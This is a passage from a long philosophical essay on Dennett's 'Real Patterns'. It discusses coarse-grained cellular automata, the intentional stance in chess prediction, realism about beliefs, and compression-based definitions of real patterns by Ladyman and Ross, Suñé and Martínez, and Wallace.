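One can check the result by hand. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five black cells in a row one step earlier. Those five can arise only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. This is rule 128, one of the simplest rules. Under rule 128, a stretch of black loses one cell at each end in every step, so one can predict without running a simulation that 1,000 black blocks in a row will be gone after 500 steps of rule 128.

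The coarse version of rule 146 leaves out everything that happens on a scale of less than three cells. Changing a few of these details at the start can produce differences in rule 146 that spread without limit, yet the black blocks shrink exactly as before. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), call such details relevant. In other cases coarse-graining loses only irrelevant details, which soon stop making any difference to the automaton itself. Coarse-graining rule 184, a crude model of traffic on a one-lane road, loses mostly relevant detail. With blocks of two cells, the coarse version distinguishes empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams, but it doesn't record which of the two cells in a block a single car occupies.

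Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The other sixteen were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They did not know whether these sixteen have no coarse version or their computers were too slow to find one, but later suspected the latter. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched for coarse versions within the 256 elementary rules, using blocks of up to seven cells, and still found none for the same sixteen. It is still unknown whether any exist.

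For blocks of seven, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ schemes for colouring the blocks black or white. Trying them one by one at a millisecond each would take about 10²⁸ years. Song and Grochow completed the search on a laptop by discarding whole families of schemes as soon as one example failed.

The figure of 240 also includes some very uninformative predictions. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule proven to be a universal computer, so it is the best test of whether coarse-graining can get around irreducibility. One of its coarse versions is rule 0, under which everything turns white after one step. This works because rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, the only block of five cells that Israeli and Goldenfeld coloured black. The coarse version therefore predicts only that rule 110 won't produce that block, a result they call trivial. Their other coarse versions of rule 110 keep almost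 all the detail. With blocks of six cells, they reduce the 64 possible blocks to 63. Israeli and Goldenfeld show that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but these may not be features anyone cares about.

The chess player in Life has features that people care about, but it doesn't meet Israeli and Goldenfeld's standard. Their method requires that two states that look the same at the coarse level always have the same coarse future. The Turing machine's states and tape satisfy this as long as no debris arrives, but chess positions don't, because two programs can reach the same position and play different moves. Knowing only the position and the goal therefore leaves some uncertainty about the next move.

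### Ninety percent of the legal moves

Dennett guesses that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves in a chess position. Suppose a position has 35 legal moves and someone who knows nothing about chess considers them equally likely. Identifying the move that will be played takes log₂ 35, or about 5.1, bits of information. The intentional stance leaves a tenth of the moves, 3.5 on average, and identifying the right one among these takes about 1.8 bits. The stance therefore saves 3.3 bits, a little under two-thirds of the total. Ruling out nine-tenths of the moves saves log₂ 10 bits however many legal moves there are.

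This assumes that the player always makes one of the remaining moves. If the player makes a ruled-out move one time in twenty, the average saving falls to about 2.9 bits, because the predictor has to allow for those moves too.

The remaining uncertainty grows quickly over a game. With 3.5 equally likely candidates for each of a player's forty moves, the chance of guessing all forty is about one in 6 × 10²¹. The intentional stance will therefore almost never predict the course of a whole game, even though it does well on each move. But anyone who follows chess can predict with some confidence that a much stronger player will beat a weaker one.

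The two predictions are compatible because very many different games end with the same winner. If the weaker player defends against one threat, the stronger player makes another. The predictor doesn't need to know which threat it will be, only that the stronger player will usually find one and want to use it. Errors about individual moves mostly don't matter, just as the small details of rule 146 don't affect the black blocks.

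Small advantages also add up. Suppose a game consists of 41 small contests, the stronger player has a 60 percent chance of winning each, and whoever wins more contests wins the game. The stronger player then wins about 90 percent of games. In real chess, moves don't count equally, since one blunder can outweigh thirty good moves, but the model shows how someone can be fairly sure who will win even when they are unsure about every stage.

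This second prediction saves few bits. If the two players had seemed equally likely to win, the result was worth one bit, and a 90 percent forecast saves only about half of it, much less than the 3.3 bits saved on a single move. Someone who had bet on the game would still rather have the forecast of the winner, because the number of bits saved measures how much uncertainty a prediction removes, not whether that uncertainty mattered to anyone.

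The forecast depends on the players' goals as well as their strength. In Dennett's example the machine plays against itself, so neither side is stronger and there is no favourite. If someone has paid the stronger of two players to lose, that player's skill makes their defeat more likely. A predictor who knows about the bribe should bet on the weaker player, and doesn't need to know any of the moves to do so.

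## Are the beliefs real, or only useful to the predictor?

Someone who bets against the bribed chess player assumes that the player wants to lose. The bettor may win, but that doesn't settle whether the player really has this want or whether it is only a device for predicting what he does. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares five philosophers' answers to this question. Jerry Fodor thinks that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, as definite as cells or viruses. Donald Davidson thinks they are real in the way temperatures are, whichever scale we use. Paul Churchland denies that they exist and expects neuroscience to replace them. Richard Rorty, as Dennett first presented him, thinks the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett calls his own view "mild realism" and places it between Davidson's and Rorty's.

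### Centres of gravity

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is the average position of its parts, weighted by how heavy they are. The centre of gravity of a wedding ring is in the hole, where there is no gold, so nobody could find it by taking the ring apart. But centres of gravity are useful. A bus parked on a slope tips over if a vertical line through its centre of gravity falls outside its wheels, so an engineer can predict whether it will tip without considering every seat and bolt separately.

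Critics objected to Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity for opposite reasons. Peter Smith said that centres of gravity are useful fictions. Treating the attraction between the earth and the moon as one between two point masses is a good first approximation, but it is false. Smith thought the comparison was a bad one because Dennett claims that the intentional stance reveals a pattern that is really there. Fred Dretske objected that centres of gravity are perfectly real, since the earth pulls on every part of the moon and the sum of these pulls acts through a point.

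Dennett replies that they are mixing up two questions. The first is whether abstract objects exist at all, and the answer is the same for sensible and silly ones. For example, he defines "Dennett's lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It has the same metaphysical status as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. The second question, which he thinks is the one that matters, is which abstract objects deserve a place in science. Centres of gravity do because they help us represent real forces.

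Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, asks what this usefulness consists in. If it is only success in prediction, instrumentalists can accept it too, since they treat theories as tools for prediction without claiming that the things the theories mention exist. If it is agreement with some independent reality, Dennett has to say what that reality is. This is easy for centres of gravity, which anyone can calculate from the weights and positions of an object's parts, but nobody knows how to calculate a belief from the state of a brain.

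### Sentences in the brain

Fodor's view would make this possible in principle. He holds that the brain has its own language, "Mentalese", and that believing something means having a Mentalese sentence with that meaning stored in the right way. His best argument is that this would explain why ascribing beliefs works. If people behave as though they had definite beliefs, the obvious explanation is that something equally definite produces the behaviour, with slips and distractions blurring the result. Dennett compares this to the program behind frames A to F, which started from a perfect bar code.

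Dennett made three more frames to show another way that definite patterns can arise. In the first, the black dots are densest around five columns and thin out gradually on either side, leaving no edges. A second program then repeatedly picks three dots, one above the other, and gives all three the colour of the majority. The majority is black 78 percent of the time in a column where 70 percent of the dots are black, but only 22 percent of the time where 30 percent are. Repeated voting therefore pushes the columns towards solid black or solid white, and bars with fairly sharp edges appear, although neither program contained a bar.

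Someone who looks closely can still tell the two processes apart, because voting leaves more of the edges one dot out of place. Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore this difference and call both results bar code.

Dennett and Churchland think that language makes beliefs seem more definite than the brain states behind them. Those states vary in many dimensions, but people have to report them in separate words. Someone who half trusts a colleague may have to answer yes or no if asked whether the colleague is trustworthy. Orderly reasoning also doesn't require stored rules. Natural selection shaped birds' wings to conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though the wings contain no statement of those principles.

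This makes Fodor's explanation optional but doesn't refute it, and Dennett doesn't claim it does. He does argue that looking inside the head would not settle the matter as easily as Fodor supposes. Fodor and Ernie Lepore had suggested that ascribing beliefs would be useful even if people who believe *p* and "if *p* then *q*" believed *q* only 87 percent of the time. In *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993), Dennett replies that nobody could measure such a rate independently. He imagines a 999-page true-or-false questionnaire on which people accept both premises but reject the conclusion 13 percent of the time. The best explanation may be that they misunderstood a sentence, in which case they did not believe it. Finding Mentalese sentences in their brains wouldn't help until somebody had translated them and shown that they were beliefs rather than memorised sentences. Dennett thinks anyone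 doing this would have to assume that the people are mostly rational.

He may be right about how the translation would have to start, but a well-tested translation of Mentalese could still show that somebody had drawn a bad inference. Similarly, codebreakers who have worked out a cipher from thousands of messages can recognise a misspelt word in the next one.

Another of Dennett's examples counts against treating beliefs as separate parts. Suppose a surgeon tried to install the belief that snow is white in someone who had never heard of winter. The patient might say "snow is white" when asked, but he couldn't tell snow from bubble gum. Dennett concludes that the patient would not have the belief, because having it requires having many others.

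### Could neuroscience do better?

Churchland agrees that ascribing beliefs has worked remarkably well so far. He expects neuroscience to find a pattern that predicts behavior so much better that people will stop ascribing beliefs, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett calls this expectation a hunch. A description of every neuron would predict behavior with fewer errors than beliefs do, but it would be too cumbersome to use.

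In *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, Champagne (2013) thinks this is unfair to Churchland and gives him a stronger argument. If the aim is a complete science, it doesn't matter how convenient a description is or how many millennia the work takes. Matter contains no noise, since noise is only what a description fails to capture. One could work out who is sitting in which room from a full account of their particles, but not the positions of the particles from knowing who is sitting there.

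Champagne then rejects this argument because no science could meet its standard. A ban on noise would rule out neuroscience as well as psychology. Astronomers explain the planets by using Newton's laws to compress the record of their past positions, and this leaves out many details.

This is a good reply to the demand for completeness, but not to Churchland's prediction. Neuroscientists could find a compressed description that was more accurate than beliefs and not much harder to use. Astronomers once used circles moving on circles as a compressed description of the planets' motions, and gave them up when they found something better. Dennett accepts that beliefs could be replaced in a similar way, but he would bet against it.

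### The eye of the beholder

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires. Dennett imagines that Rorty would explain its success as mutual encouragement, in which people think it works because everyone else who uses it says so. This is partly true, since people often keep appointments because others expect them to, so the practice helps create the order people use it to predict.

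Dennett answers by comparing belief attribution with astrology, which also has an elaborate system of patterns and loyal followers. He says people have got rich by selling astrological patterns to others, but never by betting on them. Someone who bets that people will keep their appointments, however, can expect to win, whatever makes them punctual. Dennett adds that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the hazards are.

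In his 1993 reply, Dennett conceded that he had been unfair to call Rorty's view "irrealism". Rorty wanted philosophers to drop the distinction between real objects and objects of thought. Dennett thinks we need it, and gives the example of Belgian gold stored at Fort Knox. If someone secretly moved the gold, it would go on stabilising the economy as long as people believed it was still there. To describe this case, we have to distinguish the gold people believe in from the real gold, which is gone.

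### Ella

W. V. Quine argued that two ways of translating a language could fit everything its speakers do and still give some sentences different meanings, with no fact about which is correct. Davidson and Dennett both accept this thesis, called the indeterminacy of translation, and extend it to beliefs.

Davidson doesn't think beliefs are any less real if there is more than one acceptable way to assign them. We measure temperatures with numbers and other people's thoughts with our own sentences, and in both cases more than one assignment will do. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and temperature is real on either scale. The features that all the assignments share are the ones that matter. For example, if one day's rise in temperature is twice as large as another's in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

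If interpretations are like temperature scales, we should be able to convert one into the other without changing any predictions. Dennett thinks this may be impossible. He imagines that Brown and Jones, who earlier bet on dots, now interpret a woman called Ella. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires, but not on every detail. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

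Suppose Jones and Brown each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about Ella and get 900 right. They are both right 850 times and both wrong 50 times. They disagree on the other 100, and each is right about half of these. If Ella kills herself, that is one of the 50 cases where only Brown is right. Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster.

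Dennett concludes that there could be two equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour, with no deeper fact to settle which one captures her real beliefs. The choice between them would be up to the observer. Dennett doesn't think every interpretation is acceptable, since some can be defended only with increasingly far-fetched excuses.

A tie like this could be due to a lack of data. If Brown would be right in 55 percent of their disagreements in the long run, it would take about 400 disagreements for his lead to reach two standard errors. At their present rate of disagreement, that means 4,000 predictions. The tie would also break if there were a pattern in who is right. If, when they disagreed, Brown were always right about serious decisions and Jones about everything else, a third interpreter could combine their methods and get 950 predictions right. Dennett admits that many ties would break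 in such ways, and claims only that some might not.

The tie also depends on counting a suicide and a dinner order equally. Scoring the predictions in bits doesn't change this. If Brown had put the chance of suicide at 60 percent and Jones at 1 percent, Ella's death would add 0.7 bits to Brown's error score and 6.6 to Jones's. Jones could make up the difference by scoring a tenth of a bit better than Brown on each of 59 dinner orders. Ella's friends would still have good reason to prefer Brown's interpretation, because they care more about her life than her dinner orders. This fits Dennett's view that the choice between interpretations is practical.

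Knowledge of Ella's brain would not necessarily reveal a deeper fact about what she believed. Dennett accepts that the evidence will favour Brown in the last seconds before she acts, and that someone with enough detail might have predicted her decision much earlier. But this person would be using the design or physical stance, and knowing what Ella was going to do doesn't by itself show which beliefs she had.

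Fodor would disagree, since he thinks Ella's brain contains sentences that settle what she believes. Dennett says this kind of indeterminacy is possible if Fodor's explanation is wrong, so Ella's case can't be used as an argument against Fodor. It is a stronger objection to Davidson's comparison with temperature, because Brown and Jones expect different things to happen, while people using Celsius and Fahrenheit don't.

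### The "Free Lunch" sign

Dennett holds that beliefs can cause things, even if they are abstract objects. Several readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought he was denying this. He replied in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power, which they can test by changing one thing and seeing what else changes. His example is a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to its readers affects the size of the crowd more than changing its colour or typeface.

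Successful prediction isn't enough to establish a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the needle down doesn't make it rain. Comparing the crowds in New York and Tokyo would be a poor experiment, because the cities differ in many ways besides language. A better experiment would test signs in English and Japanese in both cities. If each sign drew a crowd only where most people could read it, its meaning would be the likely cause.

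The experimenter could then leave the sign alone and tell people that the offer ended yesterday, or remove the sign and spread a rumour of free lunch. If the size of the crowd depended on what people believed in all these cases, the experiment would show that their belief explains it, just as a drug trial shows that a drug works. Prediction under changed conditions therefore amounts to causal explanation, provided that someone makes the changes deliberately and they affect the outcome only through the belief. Brown and Jones could also test their interpretations this way, for example by giving Ella good news and seeing who predicts her reaction.

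Engel objects, using a problem raised by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. When a New Yorker walks into the restaurant, events in her nerves and muscles are already enough to cause each step. If her belief is also a cause, either each step has two sufficient causes or the belief contributes nothing beyond those physical events. Engel also asks why beliefs should match physical events so reliably. If laws connect the two, beliefs may reduce to brain states after all, and if no laws do, the match looks like a coincidence.

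Dennett gives an example of a regularity that is neither a law of nature nor a coincidence. Cars usually start only when someone uses a key. Manufacturers designed them that way because cars are worth stealing and locks are cheap. Evolution and learning could similarly produce reliable connections between beliefs and behaviour, using different mechanisms in different brains.

Kim's problem is harder because nobody can change a person's belief without changing her brain, so no experiment can show that the belief adds anything to what the neurons do. But if her neurons had fired slightly differently and she had still believed that lunch was free, she would still have gone in. This makes the belief a better explanation of why she went in than the exact state of her neurons. In a passage that Engel quotes, Davidson gives the example of an accident that happens because the road is slippery. Ice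 or oil could make the road slippery, and the slipperiness doesn't exert any force beyond theirs, but most people would still say that it caused the accident.

### What recognising a pattern presupposes

In his essay "Pattern and Being" (1993), the philosopher John Haugeland accused Dennett of vacillating between asking whether a pattern is real and asking whether its elements are. Dennett accepted this criticism and said he should have asked about a pattern's features, such as the black bars, which exist only as parts of the pattern.

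Haugeland also thought that Dennett used "pattern" in two senses, sometimes for what an observer can recognise and sometimes for what is there regardless of any observer. Engel's example is a flock of birds in a V, which could be a property of the flock or just something we see in it. Dennett replies that the definition of randomness connects the two senses, because any series that isn't random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if it had to be the whole universe. Engel thinks this answers the objection.

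But Haugeland meant something more demanding by "recognise". A participant in *Reading for Feburary*, an online discussion of the essay opened by Streetlight (2016), explains that to recognise an object, an observer must be committed to standards that such objects have to meet, and must be able to tell when something has gone wrong. For example, if a piece that looks like a bishop moves straight ahead, a chess player concludes that the move was illegal or that the piece isn't a bishop. Someone who accepted every move would not be recognising bishops.

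The standard for beliefs is rationality. Suppose Ella accepts *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but denies *q*. An interpreter has to ask whether she has made a mistake or he has misunderstood her. This question doesn't arise for a program that compresses frames of dots, which just uses more bits to record each exception to the bar code pattern. Dennett loses this distinction when he calls both Ella's lapses and her interpreters' mistakes "noise".

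Dennett replies that he used "recognition" to mean only telling things apart and reacting to them differently. He adds that one can recognise a pattern without first recognising its elements. The words "boat" and "coat" differ only in their first letter, but a reader may recognise "boat" from the context and only then make out the *b*.

They also disagree about where the standards come from. Haugeland thinks they are social, and that without them nothing is an object *for* an animal or a chess computer. A chess computer can't cheat, tip over the table or lose on purpose to cheer up a friend. Dennett agrees that its options are limited, but says he could have used a robot that gathers firewood as his example instead. He thinks evolution produced creatures that avoided errors long before there were societies to enforce rules.

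The firewood robot is a good counterexample to the claim that only social beings can have beliefs and goals, at least if prediction is the test. It doesn't address Haugeland's point about the observer, who still needs some standard for telling the robot's mistakes from their own.

### Realist or instrumentalist?

Engel thinks Dennett wavers between realism and instrumentalism. He quotes a passage from *The Intentional Stance* in which Dennett writes that, strictly speaking, there are no such things as beliefs. Elsewhere in the book, Dennett calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon, but adds that one can discern it only by adopting a certain predictive strategy. Engel doesn't see how belief can be objective if it can be discerned only that way.

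Dennett says he once let the philosopher Ned Block call him an instrumentalist but will never do so again, because people then assumed that any refutation of instrumentalism refuted him. He also regrets the label "mild realism", at least as a tactical mistake. He refuses to choose another label until philosophers agree on whether smiles, voices and centres of gravity are real. When Fodor and Lepore argued that beliefs a creature doesn't *really* have can't help it survive, Dennett asked whether a sailboat's low centre of gravity can't help it stay upright.

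Dennett can reasonably refuse the label if the question is whether abstract objects exist in general, but his refusal is a less satisfying answer to Engel, who wants to know what beliefs in particular are. Still, Dennett's two claims are compatible. How well an interpretation predicts someone is an objective fact, even though there may be no fact about which of two equally good interpretations is right, so he can't always say what a person really believes.

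Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, defends the same mixture of objective compression and practical choice, and adds an account of how people come to see the patterns they do. On this account, the brain learns to predict sensory input by looking for simple, accurate models, and ordinary objects and selves are patterns it finds this way. If he is right, people's everyday picture of the world reflects structure in the data they receive. But he explicitly sets aside questions about norms and reasons, so his defence doesn't answer Haugeland.

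Champagne defends Dennett by asking what it takes for anything to exist. He quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who imagined an atom whose mass was nothing at one moment and a ton at the next, and which jumped from place to place with no regularity. Peirce denied that such an atom would exist. The philosopher Don Ross, who adds formal conditions to Dennett's test, concludes that reality consists of patterns "all the way down". If so, being patterns doesn't make beliefs less real than atoms. The lost sock centre still doesn't count as real, because knowing its location wouldn't help anyone predict anything, including where to find the socks.

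## What does a real pattern need besides compression?

Unlike the lost sock centre, some silly patterns help with prediction, which makes them harder to exclude. For example, we could add a pointless clause to the rule for a frame of bar code with 10 percent noise, such as "except that dot 317 has the opposite colour". In a suitable code the clause takes about ten bits, and it usually creates one more exception, which takes about three. If stating bar code takes 400 bits, the plain rule saves 78 bits on the frame, and the rule with the clause still saves about 65. By Dennett's definition, both describe real patterns. There are 900 such rules, one for each dot, and over 400,000 that change two dots.

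Very short data have the same problem. Gładziejewski compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110. He counts the digits in the repeated block, adds one bit for each digit the description gets wrong, and ignores the cost of the instruction to repeat. Repeating 01 eight times takes 2 bits and makes ten errors, for a total of 12 bits. Repeating 01101111 twice takes 8 bits and makes two errors, for a total of 10. Copying the string takes 16. So the string contains at least two overlapping patterns. (There is a better one that he doesn't list: repeating 01101110 twice takes 8 bits and makes no errors.)

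The pattern that repeats 01 gets ten digits out of sixteen wrong, which is worse than guessing. It seems to save bits only because one bit per error isn't enough to say where the errors are. There are 8,008 ways to choose ten digits out of sixteen, so identifying the right ten takes 13 bits. Adding the 2 bits for the pattern makes 15, and stating that there are ten errors takes a few more, so the full description is longer than the original 16 bits. Gładziejewski simplified the accounting on purpose, but with so few digits the simplification changes whether the pattern saves any bits.

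### The choice of language

The machine that runs the programs is called the reference machine, and choosing one amounts to choosing a language. Chaitin showed that changing the language adds only a fixed number of bits, however long the data are. But that number can exceed the number of bits a pattern saves on a given set of data, and someone could build a machine that prints any data they choose when given a single digit.

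Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability* (2021), cite the philosopher Stephen Petersen's answer that a small enough reference machine introduces negligible bias. Requiring a small machine rules out machines with the data already stored inside, but it doesn't help to choose between two small machines when a comparison depends on a few bits. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse also thinks the choice of machine matters too little to cause trouble in practice.

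Beliefs and goals may look simple partly because of the language we use to describe them. "She wants food" is short in English because English has the word "wants". In a language with only the terms of physics, wanting would need a very long definition, if it could be defined at all. But that definition would be needed only once. It might add more length than it saves when predicting a single act, but people use the same few words to predict one another all their lives, so the total saving would be many times the length of the definition.

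### Ladyman and Ross's definition

In their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to limit the number of real patterns. They built on Ross's *Rainforest Realism* (2000), whose title contrasts with the "desert landscape" of Quine, who wanted to admit only physical objects and sets of them. Their definition, which Suñé and Martínez quote and explain, has two clauses. A pattern is real if and only if

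1. it is projectible; and
2. it has a model that carries information about some data in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map, and no physically possible device could calculate those data from another real pattern with less logical depth.

A pattern is projectible if it allows someone to calculate unobserved cases. A law of gravity, for example, gives planets' later positions from their present positions and velocities. The rule "repeat 01101110" predicts that the seventeenth digit of Gładziejewski's string will be 0, but "repeat 01101110 twice" covers only the first sixteen digits. Ladyman and Ross require several unobserved cases, because otherwise a rule such as "given this input, print that output" would qualify. Suñé and Martínez object that one could combine all the inputs into one long input and all the outputs into one long output. But to write such a list, one would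 already need to know the outputs.

The second clause is meant to exclude patterns we could do without. It mentions a model because scientists can't always observe a pattern directly, as with the interior of the sun. It uses logical depth, Charles Bennett's measure of the computation needed to produce an object, whereas Dennett's definition used description length. The clause also mentions other real patterns. Each rival must have less depth than the last, so the comparisons eventually end despite the apparent circularity.

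The phrase "physically possible device" bears on Nozick's Martians, because if no such device could calculate a stockbroker's behaviour from his particles, then the particles don't make his beliefs redundant. McAllister objects that the phrase relies on current physics. He thinks we shouldn't assume that physicists have already found some structures when we are testing which structures exist. This objection is serious for someone who wants to build all knowledge from data alone, but Ladyman and Ross want to fit the sciences together, so they have less reason to avoid physics.

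### When one pattern makes another redundant

Suñé and Martínez think the second clause fails to exclude redundant patterns. To show this, they measure information with conditional Kolmogorov complexity. K(*S*) is the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity of a string *S*, and K(*S*|*T*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *S* when it can use another string, *T*, as input. If *S* is a recording of a conversation and *T* contains statistics about speech, K(*S*|*T*) may be well below K(*S*). The difference is the information that *T* carries about *S*:

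I(*S*:*T*) = K(*S*) − K(*S*|*T*)

They then restate Ladyman and Ross's definition, using Kolmogorov complexity instead of logical depth. A pattern *P* is real if it carries information about some data *D* and no simpler pattern is enough to reconstruct *D* completely.

The weakness is in the word "completely". Suppose *P* is a useful pattern with some random digits added. The useful part alone is simpler and carries just as much information, but because it doesn't reconstruct all the data, it doesn't count as a rival, and the padded pattern passes the test.

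Suñé and Martínez propose to compare what the two patterns contribute. A pattern *Q* is dispensable if there is another pattern *P* such that

K(*D*|*P*,*Q*) = K(*D*|*P*) and K(*P*) < K(*Q*)

A pattern *Q* is dispensable for some data if a simpler pattern *P* makes *Q* add no further information about them. A pattern is real if it carries information about some data and isn't dispensable for those data. Always preferring the shorter of two patterns would not work, because the two might be about different parts of the data.

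Gładziejewski's string is short enough for us to apply both definitions by hand. If the block 01101110 came from coin tosses, nothing shorter reproduces it, and we count no bits for the instructions, then describing the whole string takes 8 bits.

| Pattern | Bits in the pattern | Further bits needed for the string | Ladyman and Ross, as restated | Suñé and Martínez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The block, 01101110 | 8 | 0 | Real | Real |
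| First half of the block, 0110 | 4 | 4 | Real | Real |
| First half plus two useless digits, 011000 | 6 | 4 | Real | Not real |
| Every second digit of the block, 0111 | 4 | 4 | Real | Real |

The two definitions differ only on 011000. It takes 6 bits, fewer than the 8 needed for the whole string, so nothing simpler can reconstruct the string completely. But 0110 does the same with 4 bits. In reality, instructions also take up bits, so Suñé and Martínez use much longer strings in their example. They join three random strings of 200 megabytes each and repeat the result to get 1,200 megabytes of data. The program that doubles the 600-megabyte block is about 54 bytes long, small enough to ignore.

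Their definition works well against padding, including the clause about dot 317. But it is less strict than the principle behind it, which is to accept only the patterns required for a full reconstruction. The first half of the block counts as real because it is simpler than the block, even though anyone who has the whole block doesn't need it. Every second digit of the block also counts, although that selection seems arbitrary. Even eight coin tosses would contain a real pattern under the formulas, since knowing the first four leaves only four to state. Suñé and Martínez can exclude this case only because they reserve the word "pattern" for something that makes the data compressible.

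There is good reason to accept partial patterns as real. Biologists study CpG islands, stretches of DNA in which the letters C and G often occur next to each other. Knowing where these islands are isn't enough to reconstruct a genome, but it would be odd to conclude that they aren't real. Beliefs are also partial. Knowing that someone believes lunch is free may help us predict that she will go, but not which foot she will put through the door first.

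Suñé and Martínez also admit that anyone can turn a random string into a real pattern by writing it down twice and treating the result as data. They therefore require the data to come from actual research, but leave it to others to say exactly what qualifies.

### Are all patterns real?

McAllister reads the second clause in the opposite way, as allowing at most one real pattern in any data set, because the most economical description disqualifies all the others. He adds that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. The clause would have this effect if every pattern described all of the data. But the definition excludes a pattern only if its rival allows someone to calculate the data, and a partial pattern doesn't allow this. In the table, three patterns pass both definitions.

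McAllister's objection to projectibility is more general. If a pattern fits one set of data with 10 percent noise and the next with 30 percent, he says, we have only learned that the noise is higher than we thought, and any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary. But if the criterion is successful prediction, the limit is not arbitrary, because once half the dots in a frame have changed colour at random, predicting the dots from the bar code pattern is no better than tossing a coin.

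McAllister concludes that all patterns are real. He argues that the world causes every part of a measurement, so something in the world must cause whatever part we pick out. He gives the example of astronomers who photographed the spectra of stars and ignored the dark lines caused by ozone in the earth's atmosphere. In 2005 R. Elizabeth Griffin used those lines to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

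The ozone lines show that what scientists had treated as noise can contain valuable information, but they also compress the data and support predictions about the atmosphere. A pattern that McAllister picked out by tossing coins would do neither. He could still say that some combination of causes produced the matching part of the measurements, but then calling a pattern "real" would no longer distinguish it from patterns we can't use to make predictions.

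### Simple models that are not compressed copies

Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, questions an earlier step in Dennett's argument. He accepts that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern, and that high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones. Dennett infers that a high-level model is a compressed description of the system's detailed behavior, and so depends on a pattern in those details. Millhouse argues that data scientists' methods complicate this inference and undermine the usual justification for calling patterns real. He later proposed a different criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern.

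The chess player in the Game of Life shows that a simple description isn't necessarily compression in the strict sense. A compressed file has to contain enough information to restore the original, and no one could reconstruct the Life grid from the chess position.

Ladyman makes a similar point about science in general in *Patterns All The Way Up*. The ideal gas laws describe a gas with three quantities, although the gas has roughly 10²³ independent ways to change, and those three quantities give its detailed behaviour only approximately or as probabilities. He now says that a real pattern must be indispensable to generalisations that predict and explain what happens in the world, including in cases not yet observed. This definition doesn't mention bits or depth.

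Ladyman also requires what he calls triangulation, meaning that a real object must show up in more than one way. The last doubters accepted atoms after several unrelated methods gave the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Geologists first proposed moving continental plates to explain rocks and fossils, and accepted them after finding matching evidence in the magnetism of the ocean floor. He thinks the Game of Life is a misleading example because a glider shows up only in the record of the cells.

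Triangulation gives a reason to reject "bar code except for dot 317", since no other measurement is likely to single out that dot. It also works for beliefs that affect several kinds of behavior. If Ella thinks a restaurant is giving away lunch, this should affect where she walks, what she tells her friends and how much money she brings. A thermostat's belief that the room is too cold affects only one switch, so it can't be triangulated this way.

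### Fluids and the worlds of quantum mechanics

In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) makes usefulness the test of a real pattern from the start. Under what he calls "Dennett's Criterion", larger objects are patterns, and whether such a pattern is real depends on how well theories that include it explain and predict.

His main example is a sealed box of fluid, a few centimetres across. If we describe the fluid as about 10²⁴ atoms, we need 6 × 10²⁴ numbers to give their positions and velocities. We can instead describe it with a few quantities, such as density and temperature, that vary smoothly across the box. If the box is three centimetres on each side and we record six quantities for every cubic millimetre, we need 162,000 numbers.

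Wallace argues that the box contains only atoms and that the fluid is a pattern in what they do. The fluid is hard to equate with the sum of the atoms, because it is continuous and they are separate points in empty space. If the fluid were only a convenient fiction, atoms would be fictions too, since a deeper theory describes them in terms of quantum fields, and physicists expect to find a deeper theory still. Physicists treat sound in a crystal as a similar pattern when they describe the crystal's vibrations as a gas of particles called phonons. Wallace has also used the criterion to defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the different "worlds" are patterns in a single quantum state.

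Wallace doesn't think the criterion is enough. A physicist who calls phonons real does the same work as one who merely uses them in calculations, so it is unclear what the word "real" adds. He also sees no experiment that could settle a disagreement between two philosophers about what makes a pattern useful enough. He concludes that physical theories represent the world mathematically, and that talk of objects is our best translation of the mathematics into ordinary language. For example, the equations for fluids are the same whether we treat density as basic and calculate mass from it, or the other way round. Once we know the mathematics of the atoms, the mathematics of the fluid and how the second follows from the first, nothing about their relationship is left to explain.

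On this view, Wallace's answer to whether people have beliefs is an emphatic "YES". The theory that ascribes beliefs and desires to people predicts their behavior fairly reliably, and the best verbal description of that theory includes beliefs. Beliefs exist only at certain scales and under certain conditions, which brain damage or LSD can disrupt, but fluids and atoms have similar limits.

He presents this as a tentative extension of his view, and his caution is justified. Physicists have derived much of the theory of fluids from the behaviour of atoms, but nobody has derived the theory of belief from the behaviour of neurons. The claim therefore has to rest on people's success in predicting one another.

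### Which beliefs and goals survive?

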